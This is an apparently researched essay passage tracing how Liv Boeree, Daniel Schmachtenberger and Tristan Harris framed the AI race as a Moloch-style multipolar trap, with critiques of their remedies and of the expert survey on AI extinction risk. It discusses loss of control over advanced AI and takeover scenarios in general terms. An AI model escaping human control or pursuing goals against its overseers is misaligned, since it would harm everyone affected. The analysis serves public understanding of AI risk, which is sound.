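Harris also shared a stage with Liv Boeree on the May 2023 cruise where he and Raskin gave the AI Dilemma talk. Summit's *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree Talk Game Theory* introduces their session with the question of what climate change, political polarisation, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI have in common. Their answer was misaligned incentives, the mechanism behind a multipolar trap. Harris knew the idea from social media and from Schmachtenberger. Boeree had come to it through poker, charity and Scott Alexander's essay, and was making videos about it before Harris and Raskin first gave the AI Dilemma talk.

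### A poker player with several audiences

Boeree studied physics and astrophysics at the University of Manchester and had planned to do a doctorate. She told the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Liv Boeree* (2024), that she left in 2005 with student debts, applied to television game shows, and learned poker on one where beginners competed for £100,000. She didn't win, but she kept playing. Rebel Wisdom, a British interview channel, says she won more than $4 million on the international circuit. TRIGGERnometry's *How the Media Broke the World* (2023) describes her as the only woman to have won both a World Series of Poker bracelet and a European Poker Tour event. She retired from professional play in 2019.

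Her charity work brought her close to the rationalist community. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she recalls that a group of Swiss philosophers introduced her and several other poker players to effective altruism around 2014. Effective altruists try to find where money and time do the most good, and many of them worried about advanced AI long before the general public. That year she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which asked poker players to donate and has since raised more than $14 million. She later became an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, according to IAI's *Liv Boeree*.

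She also had friends and listeners in metacrisis circles. Rebel Wisdom's Alexander Beiner interviewed her about Moloch and existential risk, Schmachtenberger was the first guest on her own podcast, and Jim Rutt appeared on it later. She found audiences outside both communities too. In August 2022 she discussed Moloch for about 29 minutes and beauty for another 12 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Liv Boeree*. She appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in January 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an interview with her on 16 March 2023, *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*.

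Poker suited her to this work. She could explain game theory from experience, and nobody could easily accuse her of disliking competition.

### Beauty filters and headlines

Boeree made the YouTube videos "Moloch: The Beauty Wars" and "Moloch: The Media Wars". Bankless' *Why Can't We Have Nice Things* lists the beauty video among the resources for its interview with her, so the video was online by the interview's date, which upcarta's *Liv Boeree* gives as 9 January 2023. Both videos appear in the notes to Boeree and Schmachtenberger's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (2023), which she released on 30 March. In that episode she described Moloch as the god of unhealthy competition and "the bad guy of humanity's story".

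The beauty video began with Boeree's own experience, which she described in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). She would upload a photograph of herself that she liked to Instagram, apply a filter, look back at the original, and find that she no longer liked it. She attributed this to what the app rewards rather than to vanity or low self-esteem. More attractive pictures get more likes, which bring followers, so aspiring influencers have a reason to use the latest "beauty weapons". Once a few people use them, unfiltered faces look worse by comparison and others have to follow. Salvo's *From Pokémon to Beauty Filters* reports her telling Fridman that when everyone uses filters, what counts as normal shifts, and people need a stronger filter to stand out. People end up liking their own faces less without gaining any advantage.

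Her argument about the news follows the same steps. A few large organisations such as NBC once dominated the business, and then the internet let anyone publish. The added competition did not improve journalism as it should have, because outlets were competing for attention, and headlines that make people angry or afraid get more of it. Editors who refuse to use such headlines lose readers to those who do. Boeree blamed this pressure for clickbait and much of the culture war online.

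The two examples teach well because viewers have felt the pressure themselves, whereas few have felt the pressure of an arms race. They are weaker as evidence, since Boeree cited no poll to support her belief that almost every woman would say filters made her feel worse. Instagram's owner also built the trap that users are in, and it profits because the extra activity brings in advertising revenue. Someone who blames "Moloch" may overlook that company, even though it is the one party that could remove the filters immediately.

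Like Alexander, Boeree knew that the name was a device. She told Clearer Thinking that it gives people an enemy with a face, like the last monster in a video game. She also judged whether competition was healthy by whether the reward for an individual player matches what is good for everyone. Her examples of healthy competition were the Olympic Games and the teams at CERN that raced to find the Higgs boson. When the reward doesn't match, the players will damage the whole even if none of them wants to.

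She added that traps form more easily when players can't see what the others are doing, when cheating has a large benefit and a small downside, when nobody is in charge, and when there are many players. Doping shows why secrecy and the number of players matter. Suppose a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has a 5 per cent chance of being on drugs. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 30 are clean is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, which leaves a 79 per cent chance of facing at least one cheat. That suspicion alone may lead the runner to cheat too, even if every opponent is in fact clean.

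### The conversation with Schmachtenberger

Boeree released her conversation with Schmachtenberger six days after the Center for Humane Technology released the AI Dilemma as a podcast. Win-Win's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023) calls the hour-and-a-half conversation the first episode of Win-Win, her podcast on how to get the benefits of competition without the damage. A copy of the YouTube page saved in September 2023 or later shows 265,987 views, less than a tenth as many as the AI Dilemma video.

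Boeree and Schmachtenberger started with Moloch and her usual examples, which included beauty filters, arms races and overfishing, according to a written summary titled *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*. They traced all of these to a lack of trust, to quick rewards and delayed damage, and to the ease of leaving others to bear the damage.

After ten minutes the two speakers turned to the metacrisis, which they defined as a time when catastrophic risks to the whole world are growing in both number and probability. Earlier civilisations collapsed too, but only locally. Nuclear weapons were the first technology able to destroy everything quickly, while industrial growth runs into the planet's limits more slowly. The speakers also described the post-war order more darkly than Schmachtenberger had in 2021, when he treated it mainly as a success that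 had run its course. They now argued that the arrangements that prevented a nuclear war had also brought the ecological limits closer and made countries so dependent on one another that a failure in one place can spread everywhere.

The next chapter is called "Bad People or Bad System?" Boeree answered that question in November, telling Clearer Thinking that Moloch doesn't require sadists, because decent people under pressure will do the harm, but that a few selfish people usually have to do it first. Schmachtenberger's attractors came up soon afterwards, and he and Boeree wanted the third attractor to have enough checks and balances that nobody holds unlimited power.

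The next 25 minutes or so were the most original part of the conversation. People who worry about AI often use the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore turns the whole world into them. Schmachtenberger and Boeree argued that people already live inside a misaligned superintelligence of this kind, global capitalism. In their account, its goal is to turn labour, ideas and natural resources into capital, which takes the place of the paperclips. Its intelligence comes from the millions of people who apply their own to whatever makes money, and it corrects itself through prices and profits, which reward whatever serves the goal. Nobody controls it, and it takes no account of anything without a price.

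The rationalist writer Gwern rejects a similar argument in a comment reproduced in Hear This Idea's notes to its interview with Boeree. Gwern calls corporations "extremely stupid" and far less intelligent than the people in them combined. He argues that corporations can't copy themselves reliably, so a well-run firm doesn't spread through the economy the way a fitter virus spreads through a population. The same notes cite research by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who looked at more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow.

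Schmachtenberger and Boeree could reply that they meant the market as a whole, which may push steadily towards profit even if most firms are clumsy. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If competition weeds out badly run companies only slowly, many companies have enough slack to pursue goals besides profit. Governments have also made companies pay for some harms they used to ignore, such as injuries at work, while the paperclip maximiser is frightening because nobody can make it change its goal. The comparison works better as a description of a tendency than as a claim about a superintelligence.

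Almost an hour in, they reached AI. They argued that Moloch drives its development because the companies that build it belong to the misaligned system and serve that system's goal. They also repeated Schmachtenberger's point that AI speeds up every other race, and summed it up by calling AI "omni-use". The term extends "dual-use", which describes technologies with both civilian and military applications. They said anyone with a motive and the means will apply AI to whatever they want, so the risk does not depend on AGI. They added that modern AI systems are so hard to understand from the inside that regulators will struggle to control them.

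About the last ten minutes dealt with cooperation and what listeners should do. They wanted more international cooperation on AI, involving more groups, and a precautionary approach because some damage cannot be undone. They asked people who build technology to study its risks as seriously as its opportunities, and companies to pursue broader goals than short-term profit. These proposals are weak given the diagnosis, because if the system punishes any company that puts other goals ahead of profit, as they had argued for most of an hour, asking companies to choose better goals will achieve little.

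### The TED talk

Boeree gave a talk of about eleven minutes, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, at TED's conference on AI in October 2023, and TED published the video on 9 November. She opened with good competition, such as car makers competing to build safer cars, then turned to problems with beauty filters, the news, plastic pollution, deforestation and greenhouse gases. She said the fault in each lay more in the game than in capitalism alone. She then introduced Moloch and the story of child sacrifice. She said that editors now sacrifice their integrity for clicks and polluters sacrifice the biosphere for profit.

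Boeree turned to AI after showing her audience the same pattern several times. AI companies compete for computing power, money and talented staff, and the pressure to go fast makes them neglect slower work such as safety testing. She asked the audience to imagine a chief executive who sincerely believes their team can build powerful AI safely. A less careful team may get there first, a problem Bostrom had described in 2017, so the executive can conclude that going faster is the responsible thing to do. Every rival who thinks the same way can conclude this too. Most of the companies also have investors who want returns soon, whatever the founders' mission.

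Boeree illustrated the attitude that worried her by quoting a chief executive who wanted people to know that his company had made a competitor dance. She did not name him, but Topol identifies him as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, talking about Google. She told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she had wanted to go for her opponents' throats. That attitude is fine in poker, where everyone has chosen to play and only the players bear the losses, but people who never agreed to play would share the losses from a badly built AGI.

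Boeree told Topol that her case against the race depends on safety being hard. If it were "trivially easy" to make powerful AI do what people want, she would welcome more competition, because everyone would get the benefits sooner. But she had seen no convincing argument that AI was heading in the right direction, and going faster in the wrong direction doesn't help. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control can therefore accept everything she said about incentives and still want the companies to race.

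### A race to the top

Boeree told the TED audience that people had escaped from such traps before, when they saved the ozone layer and reduced nuclear arsenals. For AI, she thought that good regulation might help but that those already competing had the most influence. She called for leaders who would "flip the Moloch's playbook" and give up some of their own success for the common good. AI companies could then compete to have the best security standards or do the most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. She called this a "race to the top". She praised some leading laboratories for first steps. Topol mentions OpenAI's promise to put 20 per cent of its resources into alignment, and recalls her warning that such promises were still only words.

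Boeree's historical examples do not support her remedy well. Governments saved the ozone layer by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and they also negotiated the cuts in nuclear weapons. Neither success depended mainly on business leaders who were willing to lose. The examples are good evidence that coordination is possible, but they point towards treaties and law, which she mentioned only as something that might help.

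Safer cars are a better precedent, but car safety sells because it protects the buyer. Someone who pays for a more carefully tested chatbot also gets some benefit, such as fewer bad answers, but if the testing prevents a catastrophe, people who bought the cheaper product gain just as much from that. Companies may therefore race to the top on the kinds of safety that customers notice and neglect the kinds that worried Boeree most.

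Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for comments. One reader, who worked on AI alignment and game theory, found all of it solid except the part about leaders, which made it sound as if everything depended on whether they were willing to stop playing Moloch's game. The commenter thought that willingness might achieve nothing, for example because a leader who tried to stop would lose the job, and that how much room leaders had to stop and what they would lose by stopping probably mattered more. The commenter therefore saw the task as changing companies' situation so that they could compete on safety, rather than telling them that they should.

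A speech or a petition may change what a chief executive wants to do, but changing what they can do without falling behind competitors takes something like a law that binds every company, a customer who refuses to buy untested systems, or investors who have agreed in advance to accept delays. Boeree seems to have accepted much of this point. A couple of months after TED released the video, she told Topol that there were two problems, the mindset of the people building AI and the trap itself, and that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the second. Her race to the top addresses the first problem directly, but it can solve the second only if somebody rewards the companies that take part.

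### From ninety minutes to eleven

The TED talk kept the full claim about the race and a simple version of the claim that separate crises share a cause, blaming Moloch for problems with plastic, news and AI. Boeree made the second claim more strongly on Clearer Thinking, where she said Moloch was arguably "the source" of the world's biggest problems and that she had heard people call it the "generator function" of many catastrophic risks. The phrase is Schmachtenberger's, but he had two or three generator functions, which Boeree reduced to competition. That one category absorbed the rest of his list, including the way an economy uses up the natural systems it depends on.

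Boeree's TED talk left out other parts of the March conversation. She no longer presented capitalism as a superintelligence that had already gone wrong, and she did not mention the third attractor or the warning that a power strong enough to stop the race might become a tyranny. In March, the danger from AI lay largely in ordinary AI helping the present economy do more damage, whereas at TED the worst danger was that somebody would get AGI wrong. She also held out the hope that AGI done right could help humanity escape Moloch's traps altogether, which is much closer to Scott Alexander's benevolent superintelligence than to anything in Schmachtenberger's work.

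Time explains some of this, since eleven minutes is too short to introduce attractors and planetary limits and still get to AI. Another reason is probably that Boeree was alone at TED and making her own case, whereas Schmachtenberger was half of the conversation in March. But she still shared his concerns. In her longer interview with Topol, she worried that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen, and that a government trying to prevent this might end up deciding what everyone may read. She said she didn't know how people could avoid "tyranny or self-terminating chaos", Schmachtenberger's two bad attractors under other names.

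## Long interviews that carried the fuller metacrisis argument

Podcasts had room for the parts of the argument that Boeree cut at TED. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Harris, a campaigner against social media, and Schmachtenberger, a theorist of the metacrisis, appeared together on *The Joe Rogan Experience*. They had spoken on the Center for Humane Technology's own programme five months earlier. Rogan, an American comedian, talks to his guests for about three hours and has one of the largest audiences in podcasting. Civilization Emerging's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger* describes Harris as a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center, and Schmachtenberger as a founding member of The Consilience Project.

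### Two interviews on one day

Schmachtenberger gave two long interviews about AI, both released on 17 May 2023. One was with Curt Jaimungal, who hosts *Theories of Everything*, a programme on physics, consciousness and AI. The other was with Nate Hagens, and organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) summarises the interview's question as whether AI would help build a more stable system or tip the present one over.

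The Jaimungal interview runs for more than four hours. The chapter list in Civilization Emerging's *Ai Risks & The Metacrisis* starts with Nash equilibria, where no player can do better by changing course alone. The metacrisis comes up after 13 minutes, and the chapter on the risks of AI begins after almost two hours. A full hour, more than a talk for a general audience could easily give one topic, then goes to the problem of giving a finite description of what is good, which the chapter title equates with the alignment problem.

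Hagens and Schmachtenberger, who had already recorded five conversations together, spoke for over three hours. Forty-one minutes in, Hagens asked what the odds were that they would never get to AI. Schmachtenberger wanted to explain what human intelligence had already done to the world before asking what a stronger version would do. The format also let Hagens interrupt with questions he called naive, such as why a company seeking profit would pursue a machine that might kill everyone. Schmachtenberger replied that one could ask the same about countries and nuclear weapons.

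### From narrow goals to a misaligned economy

In his conversation with Hagens, which The Great Simplification published as a transcript, Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that achieving a goal is much easier than making sure that doing so breaks nothing else. A goal usually concerns a few measurable things and a limited group of people, while the side effects can reach anybody. His example is an agency that fights world hunger. Its managers answer for the number of people they feed, and next year's budget depends on that number, so they may promote fertilisers and pesticides that ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. This can happen without anyone in the agency meaning harm, and managers who put the pollinators first would soon lose their jobs.

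Competition then rewards those who pursue narrow goals hardest. Schmachtenberger asked Hagens to imagine hunters who revere the buffalo and refuse to castrate and whip one to make it pull a plough. Their neighbours use the plough, so they store more food, survive bad years and grow in number until the hunters cannot hold out against them. He called such a technology "obligate" because anyone who competes with its users must adopt it or something equally powerful. This was a thought experiment, and he admitted that events had not gone exactly this way anywhere.

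He uses "wisdom" mainly to mean restraint that binds everybody. He once thought the Jewish Sabbath silly, but came to see it as a way out of a multipolar trap. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead and others have to follow, until nobody has time for children, prayer or wondering which goals are worth having. A day of rest that everyone must keep, on pain of death in biblical law, removes the advantage of working all seven.

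Hagens supplied the economic part of the argument. He calls the world economy a "superorganism" because households, companies and states, each pursuing profit, together act like one creature that consumes energy and materials, with nobody in charge. Making the economy more efficient may only increase this consumption. Under the Jevons paradox, people who learn to do a job with less fuel find so many new uses for fuel that they burn more in total. Hagens said that energy efficiency had improved by 36 per cent since 1990 while energy use had grown by 63 per cent.

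If efficiency means output per unit of energy, these figures imply that world output more than doubled (1.36 × 1.63 ≈ 2.2). Energy use grew even though efficiency improved, but this does not show that better efficiency caused the growth, because rising population and incomes would have increased energy use anyway.

Schmachtenberger applied the paradox to AI, arguing that a mine slightly too expensive to run today will open once AI cuts its costs, and that the company will profit while whatever lives on the land above the ore is harmed. Hagens thought this effect would far outweigh that of the electricity and cooling water AI consumes, and wondered why people who work on climate change were not discussing it.

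### Why an obedient AI would not be enough

AI companies are part of this economy. Investors expect a return, and the law limits how much directors and shareholders lose if a product does harm. Thorough safety analysis takes time and money, so developers who focus mainly on the opportunity usually reach the market first and can spend some of their earnings on lobbying. Those who conclude that no safe version exists earn nothing and have little influence, and Schmachtenberger said the people who do the safety analysis "run tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to".

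Schmachtenberger thought good intentions offered little protection. OpenAI's founders had worried about safety and about DeepMind's lead, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to work more safely. Both companies were now in the race, and Anthropic had taken $300 million from Google. People at any such company can tell themselves that the most ethical competitor ought to win. Schmachtenberger wrongly called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was its largest investor, but the error does not affect his argument.

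He distinguished two dangers that discussions of AI often conflate. A fully autonomous AI with its own goals would be one more risk within the metacrisis, like an engineered pandemic. When armies, companies and governments use AI for their own ends, he said, it is an "accelerant" of all the risks because, as he had told Boeree, it is useful for almost any purpose.

The conclusion about alignment follows from this second danger. Even if alignment research succeeded completely, the makers of an AI would still have to choose its goals, and inside a company or a state these would be profit, security or some list of measures. Schmachtenberger did not think a longer list would help. GDP can rise with war and addiction, so one might add measures of inequality, carbon and a hundred other things. A powerful enough system could still improve every number by damaging something nobody had listed, and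 an obedient AI would do this damage more efficiently.

He added, as he had with Boeree in March, that the market already behaves like a superintelligence that runs on people, so aligning an AI to the market would mean aligning it to something misaligned. He concluded that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI "inside of capitalism" and competition between nation states, because its builders would first have to want the thriving of all life and be free to act on that.

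He also argued against an obvious alternative, an AI that tracks every side effect and plans the economy around them. It would have to control everybody, with no check on whoever captured or corrupted it, so it would lead to the oppressive attractor. In the third attractor, computing would help many people decide things together without putting anyone in charge, much as the printing press made democracy possible. *metacrisis as a framework for ai governance*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, lists Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy among his examples.

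### How much the argument proves

Schmachtenberger's case is a good answer to anyone who thinks a technical solution to alignment would be enough, because a chatbot can harm people by doing exactly what its owner wants.

The argument about measures proves less than he wanted. Hospitals, schools and ministries all work with incomplete measures, and people put up with them because they can usually notice the damage and change the rules. So the danger depends on how fast an AI acts and whether anyone can still correct it afterwards. Alignment researchers already study both questions. An AI that people could reliably correct would remove much of the danger, even if its first list of goals was poor.

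Two of his examples also count against the claim that capitalism has to end first. The Sabbath stopped a race for advantage among people who kept their property and resumed trading the next day. He also told Hagens that a government can protect its national forests from loggers because the state is stronger than any logging company. His argument is much more convincing about rivalry between states, which have no such power above them. As he pointed out, each side of an agreement between states must be able to tell whether the other is secretly breaking it.

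A deeper disagreement concerns whether the modern economy is misaligned at all. According to the LessWrong essay, textbooks on AI governance tend to accept that past societies damaged themselves but hold that industrial civilisation has, on balance, brought progress. Schmachtenberger replies in a book-length work, *Development in Progress*, that quality of life has not improved as much as lifespan, and that the usual accounts leave out side effects such as the growing risk of catastrophe. People who think the economy has mostly served human beings well will see AI as an addition to something that needs repair, while those who agree with Schmachtenberger will see it as more power for something that is already destroying what it depends on.

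He sometimes asked for less than a new civilisation. When he returned to Hagens's podcast in July 2024, he argued that if a technology might well cause irreversible catastrophe, its makers should have to prove it safe (The Great Simplification, 2024). He cited leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades and governments restricted only after lead had harmed people everywhere. Harris and Raskin had asked for something similar in the AI Dilemma talk, and a legislature could adopt such a rule without replacing the market.

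### Rogan again, without Schmachtenberger

Harris returned to Rogan's programme in December 2023, this time with Raskin. Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, a machine-made summary, begins with the use of AI to decode animal communication and the unintended consequences of infinite scroll (pages that keep loading posts as the user reaches the bottom). Both subjects are close to Raskin's work. The summary then moves from social media designed for engagement to the unexpected abilities of new AI systems, the pace of development and the need for urgent global coordination.

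The change of fellow guest probably mattered more than any change in Harris's opinions. He had appeared in 2021 with Schmachtenberger, who developed the theory, but in 2023 he appeared with the co-author of the AI Dilemma talk, which had already put parts of it into everyday language. The summary of the 2023 interview uses "unintended consequences" and "global coordination" in place of Schmachtenberger's side effects and escape from multipolar traps. The speakers may have used more of his terms than the summary preserves, but the subjects come in the same order as in the talk, with social media as the warning and AI as the larger case.

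### The narrow path

On 9 April 2025, Harris presented Schmachtenberger's two bad attractors in a much shorter form at TED in Vancouver, on the same stage where he had warned about social media eight years earlier. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) contrasts what a technology makes possible with what it will probably do. Social media made it possible for everyone to have a voice, but Harris thought its makers had paid too little attention to what it would probably do.

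He thought AI would probably lead to chaos if its power spread to everyone without matching responsibility, or to dystopia if a few companies or governments kept that power to themselves. He asked his audience to look for a narrow path between the two.

This closely matches what Schmachtenberger had told Hagens. He had said that either many groups compete and none can restrain the others, or one group restrains everyone else and nobody can restrain it. The TED talk therefore included a part of the metacrisis argument that the AI Dilemma talk had mostly left out. In 2023 Harris and Raskin had called for slower releases and stronger rules but said little about the risk that whoever enforces the rules might become a tyrant.

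The remedies are less alike. According to the LessWrong essay, Schmachtenberger's third attractor has to be something the present system could realistically turn into, rather than a utopia, to count as an attractor. It should also be stable once reached. Harris's narrow path, by contrast, requires people to keep choosing to stay on it, since they could fall off either side at any moment. TED's page for his talk, *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation* (2025), describes the path as one where power is matched with responsibility, foresight and wisdom. That description relies heavily on people's judgement and does not explain what would make responsible behaviour advantageous, which Schmachtenberger considered the hardest part.

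Harris's version is easier to act on. A government can ask whether a proposed AI law leaves dangerous power in too many hands or concentrates too much of it in too few, without needing a theory of civilisation. Similarly, the LessWrong essay says that most AI policy work tries to prevent the uncoordinated future, and that researchers' priorities would change if they were equally concerned about the authoritarian one.

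### Interviews and a film in 2025 and 2026

Harris still focused on the race in a 27 November 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, the British entrepreneur who hosts *The Diary of a CEO*. He said that companies were racing to build a superintelligent "digital god", own the world economy and gain a military advantage. He thought they were driven by the belief that "if I don't build it first, I'll lose to the other guy", according to Cockatoo's transcript. He said some executives feel they will die either way and would rather light the fire and see what happens.

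In March 2023 Harris had set aside the "AGI apocalypse" and talked about careless releases of chatbots. By the 2025 interview, the race was to build AGI, and the introduction to The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025) says that the executives leading that race privately accept a serious risk of extinction. The trap had also become partly psychological, because a company that expects its rivals to build AGI regardless has a reason to hurry even if they would rather stop, and so the expectation helps cause the race. The interview's title calls for protest, which is much closer to ordinary politics than Schmachtenberger's change of culture.

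Harris used similar arguments on other programmes in the spring of 2026. According to Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, he told the American author and podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) that AI companies' business models require them to capture as much of the world's labour market as possible. He argued that if one company hesitates, another will go ahead, so mass job losses follow either way. He also said that technologists tend to become more optimistic as the danger grows, which he put down to rationalisation. Schmachtenberger had made a similar point to Hagens about motivated reasoning, which he blamed on money, ego and the wish to win.

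The interview with Chris Williamson, another British podcaster, came out on 2 April. The Singju Post (2026) summarises Harris as saying that a "race to the bottom" was producing technologies faster than people could learn to govern them, and that the world needed "self-improving governance" guided by wisdom and prudence. StationLM's *#1079*, machine-made notes on the same interview, lists the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for checking that countries keep an AI agreement. Such checks would at least begin to address the problem of secret cheating that Schmachtenberger had raised three years before.

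Harris had returned to Hagens's programme in March, where he also gave his account of the calls from inside the AI labs. At the start of The Great Simplification (2026), he listed what he wants to avoid: misuse of AI, economic harm to ordinary people, concentrated power and surveillance of everyone. Misuse belongs to the chaotic future, while concentrated power and surveillance belong to the dystopian one. He said that many people feel overwhelmed by such lists and shut down, and that the point of seeing the risks clearly was to choose a different direction.

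In the same conversation he mentioned *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that came out later that month. Harris and heads of leading AI companies appear in it. *The Social Dilemma* had brought his argument about social media to people who would never have sought out a lecture on it, and a feature film about AI could similarly reach people who don't listen to three-hour podcasts.

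### Who was listening

The audiences were large for philosophy but small compared with television's. According to the LessWrong essay, Schmachtenberger's interviews have views in the hundreds of thousands, and the most-watched video about the metacrisis is his discussion with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. Both are concerned with meaning and attention at least as much as with AI. GBH's *Curt Jaimungal* lists 500,000 subscribers for *Theories of Everything*, but the page mentions a fellowship from 2024, so the figure is later than the interview. TED's page for Harris's talk shows 382,557 plays, without a date for the count. Rogan's programme was exclusive to Spotify in both 2021 and 2023, and Spotify did not then display play counts for episodes.

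View counts are a particularly bad measure of how much people watched of a very long interview, because someone who leaves after a few minutes counts the same as someone who stays to the end. Someone who watched only the first ninety minutes of the Jaimungal interview would have heard about equilibria, unsustainable economics and the natural selection of religions, but would have missed the chapter on AI risk. Subscriber numbers are an even worse measure, since many subscribers skip any given episode.

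A large number is also not evidence that the argument reached people who work on AI. The LessWrong essay opens with surprise that so few of them had heard of Schmachtenberger or the metacrisis, given how much his ideas draw on game theory and Moloch, and it reports only a few earlier mentions on the forum. In the slide deck *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) still treats the two as separate research fields that both began around 2018, and asks what AI governance could learn from metacrisis research.

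## Objections that the talk misled its audience

Technology journalist Steven Levy heard Harris and Raskin give the AI Dilemma talk in New York to more than a hundred guests from media, government, philanthropy and business. He criticized it the same month in a WIRED column called "How to Start an AI Panic". According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Levy thought the rhetoric sensational and compared it to the tone of *The Social Dilemma*, which reminded him of *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film that wildly exaggerated the dangers of cannabis. He agreed that people should be thoughtful about introducing AI but, as quoted in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse".

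Levy's complaint concerns how fear affects an audience's judgement, so it would apply even if every statement in the talk were true. Harris and Raskin had set the "AGI apocalypse" aside in San Francisco, but they opened the New York version with a comparison to nuclear weapons, so Levy had some basis for bringing up apocalypse.

In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, accused Harris of making a career and an income out of panic. She listed seven marks of an "AI doomer" and said he met all of them. Some fit him badly. One is the belief that only the doomer and a chosen few can stop AI, but Harris wanted companies to agree on limits and legislators to make those companies liable for harm.

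Weiss-Blatt wrote about Harris again in April 2026, in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt review of the documentary in which he appears. The film places Harris midway between people who expect doom and people who want to accelerate AI development. Weiss-Blatt replied that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers could reasonably want to know about this funding, although it does not make anything he says false. She also reports that the film's producers chose AI as their subject after watching the AI Dilemma, so any errors in the talk may have had lasting effects.

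Her own paraphrases need checking too. She writes that Harris has argued against looking to AI for help with cancer. But in the remark she quotes, he said that he would not have accepted a cure for his mother if the whole world went extinct a year later, a trade almost anybody would refuse.

### Half of AI researchers

The extinction figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Katja Grace's group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each person got a random selection of the questions, and 162 answered the one that Harris cited, which asked how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI in the future and that this would lead to human extinction or to some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent.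 A fact-check titled *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* reports that 81 people, exactly half, gave that answer or a higher one.

Critics objected that the claim was based on only 162 responses. The technology reporter Kara Swisher challenged Harris for relying on one question in an unreviewed survey, with around 150 responses. He answered, "Don't trust one survey." Micah Sifry, who writes about technology and politics, called the claim "bogus" in *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* (2023) because only about a fifth of the survey's 738 respondents had answered the question.

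Sifry's objection rests on a misunderstanding. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the numbers are small because her team gave each question to only some of the respondents, chosen at random. People seldom skipped a question they saw; in the very similar 2023 survey, 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, on average. A random sample of 162 people can represent the 738 quite well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The fact-check's criticism of Harari for writing of "over 700 top academics" in the *New York Times* is stronger, since most of them never saw this question.

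It is harder to tell whether the 738 respondents represent AI researchers in general, because five in six of the people contacted did not reply. The best answer to that doubt is a second, larger survey from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the second, they contacted around 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues, instead of two, and 2,778 took part.

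| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Share in 2023 who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment (the talk's question) | 162 | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same within 100 years | – | 655 | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 559 | 2,704 | 38% |

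A sample four times as large therefore still supported Harris's "half", but he had used the wording that produced the highest number. The first two rows of the table also show that, in both years, respondents rated AI destroying humanity through a loss of control as more likely than AI destroying humanity in any way, which is logically impossible because the second includes the first. AI Impacts suggested that chance, or the common habit of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one, might explain this.

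Several researchers also rejected the larger survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them reflected a doomer's perspective, and that some required respondents to assume somebody would build a machine better than humans at every task. This second objection applies to the last row of the table but not to the question Harris used. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how humanity would die out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others distrusted the survey because AI Impacts takes money from effective altruists, many of whom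 worry about extinction.

Grace has a good reply to the suspicion that frightened people were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group.

Grace has a weaker answer to the charge that the numbers are guesses, and she says herself that they are not reliable forecasts. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Other groups gave much lower figures for extinction. In a separate 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters,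 people who have done extremely well in forecasting contests. In one experiment, people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that this result would hold up elsewhere, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

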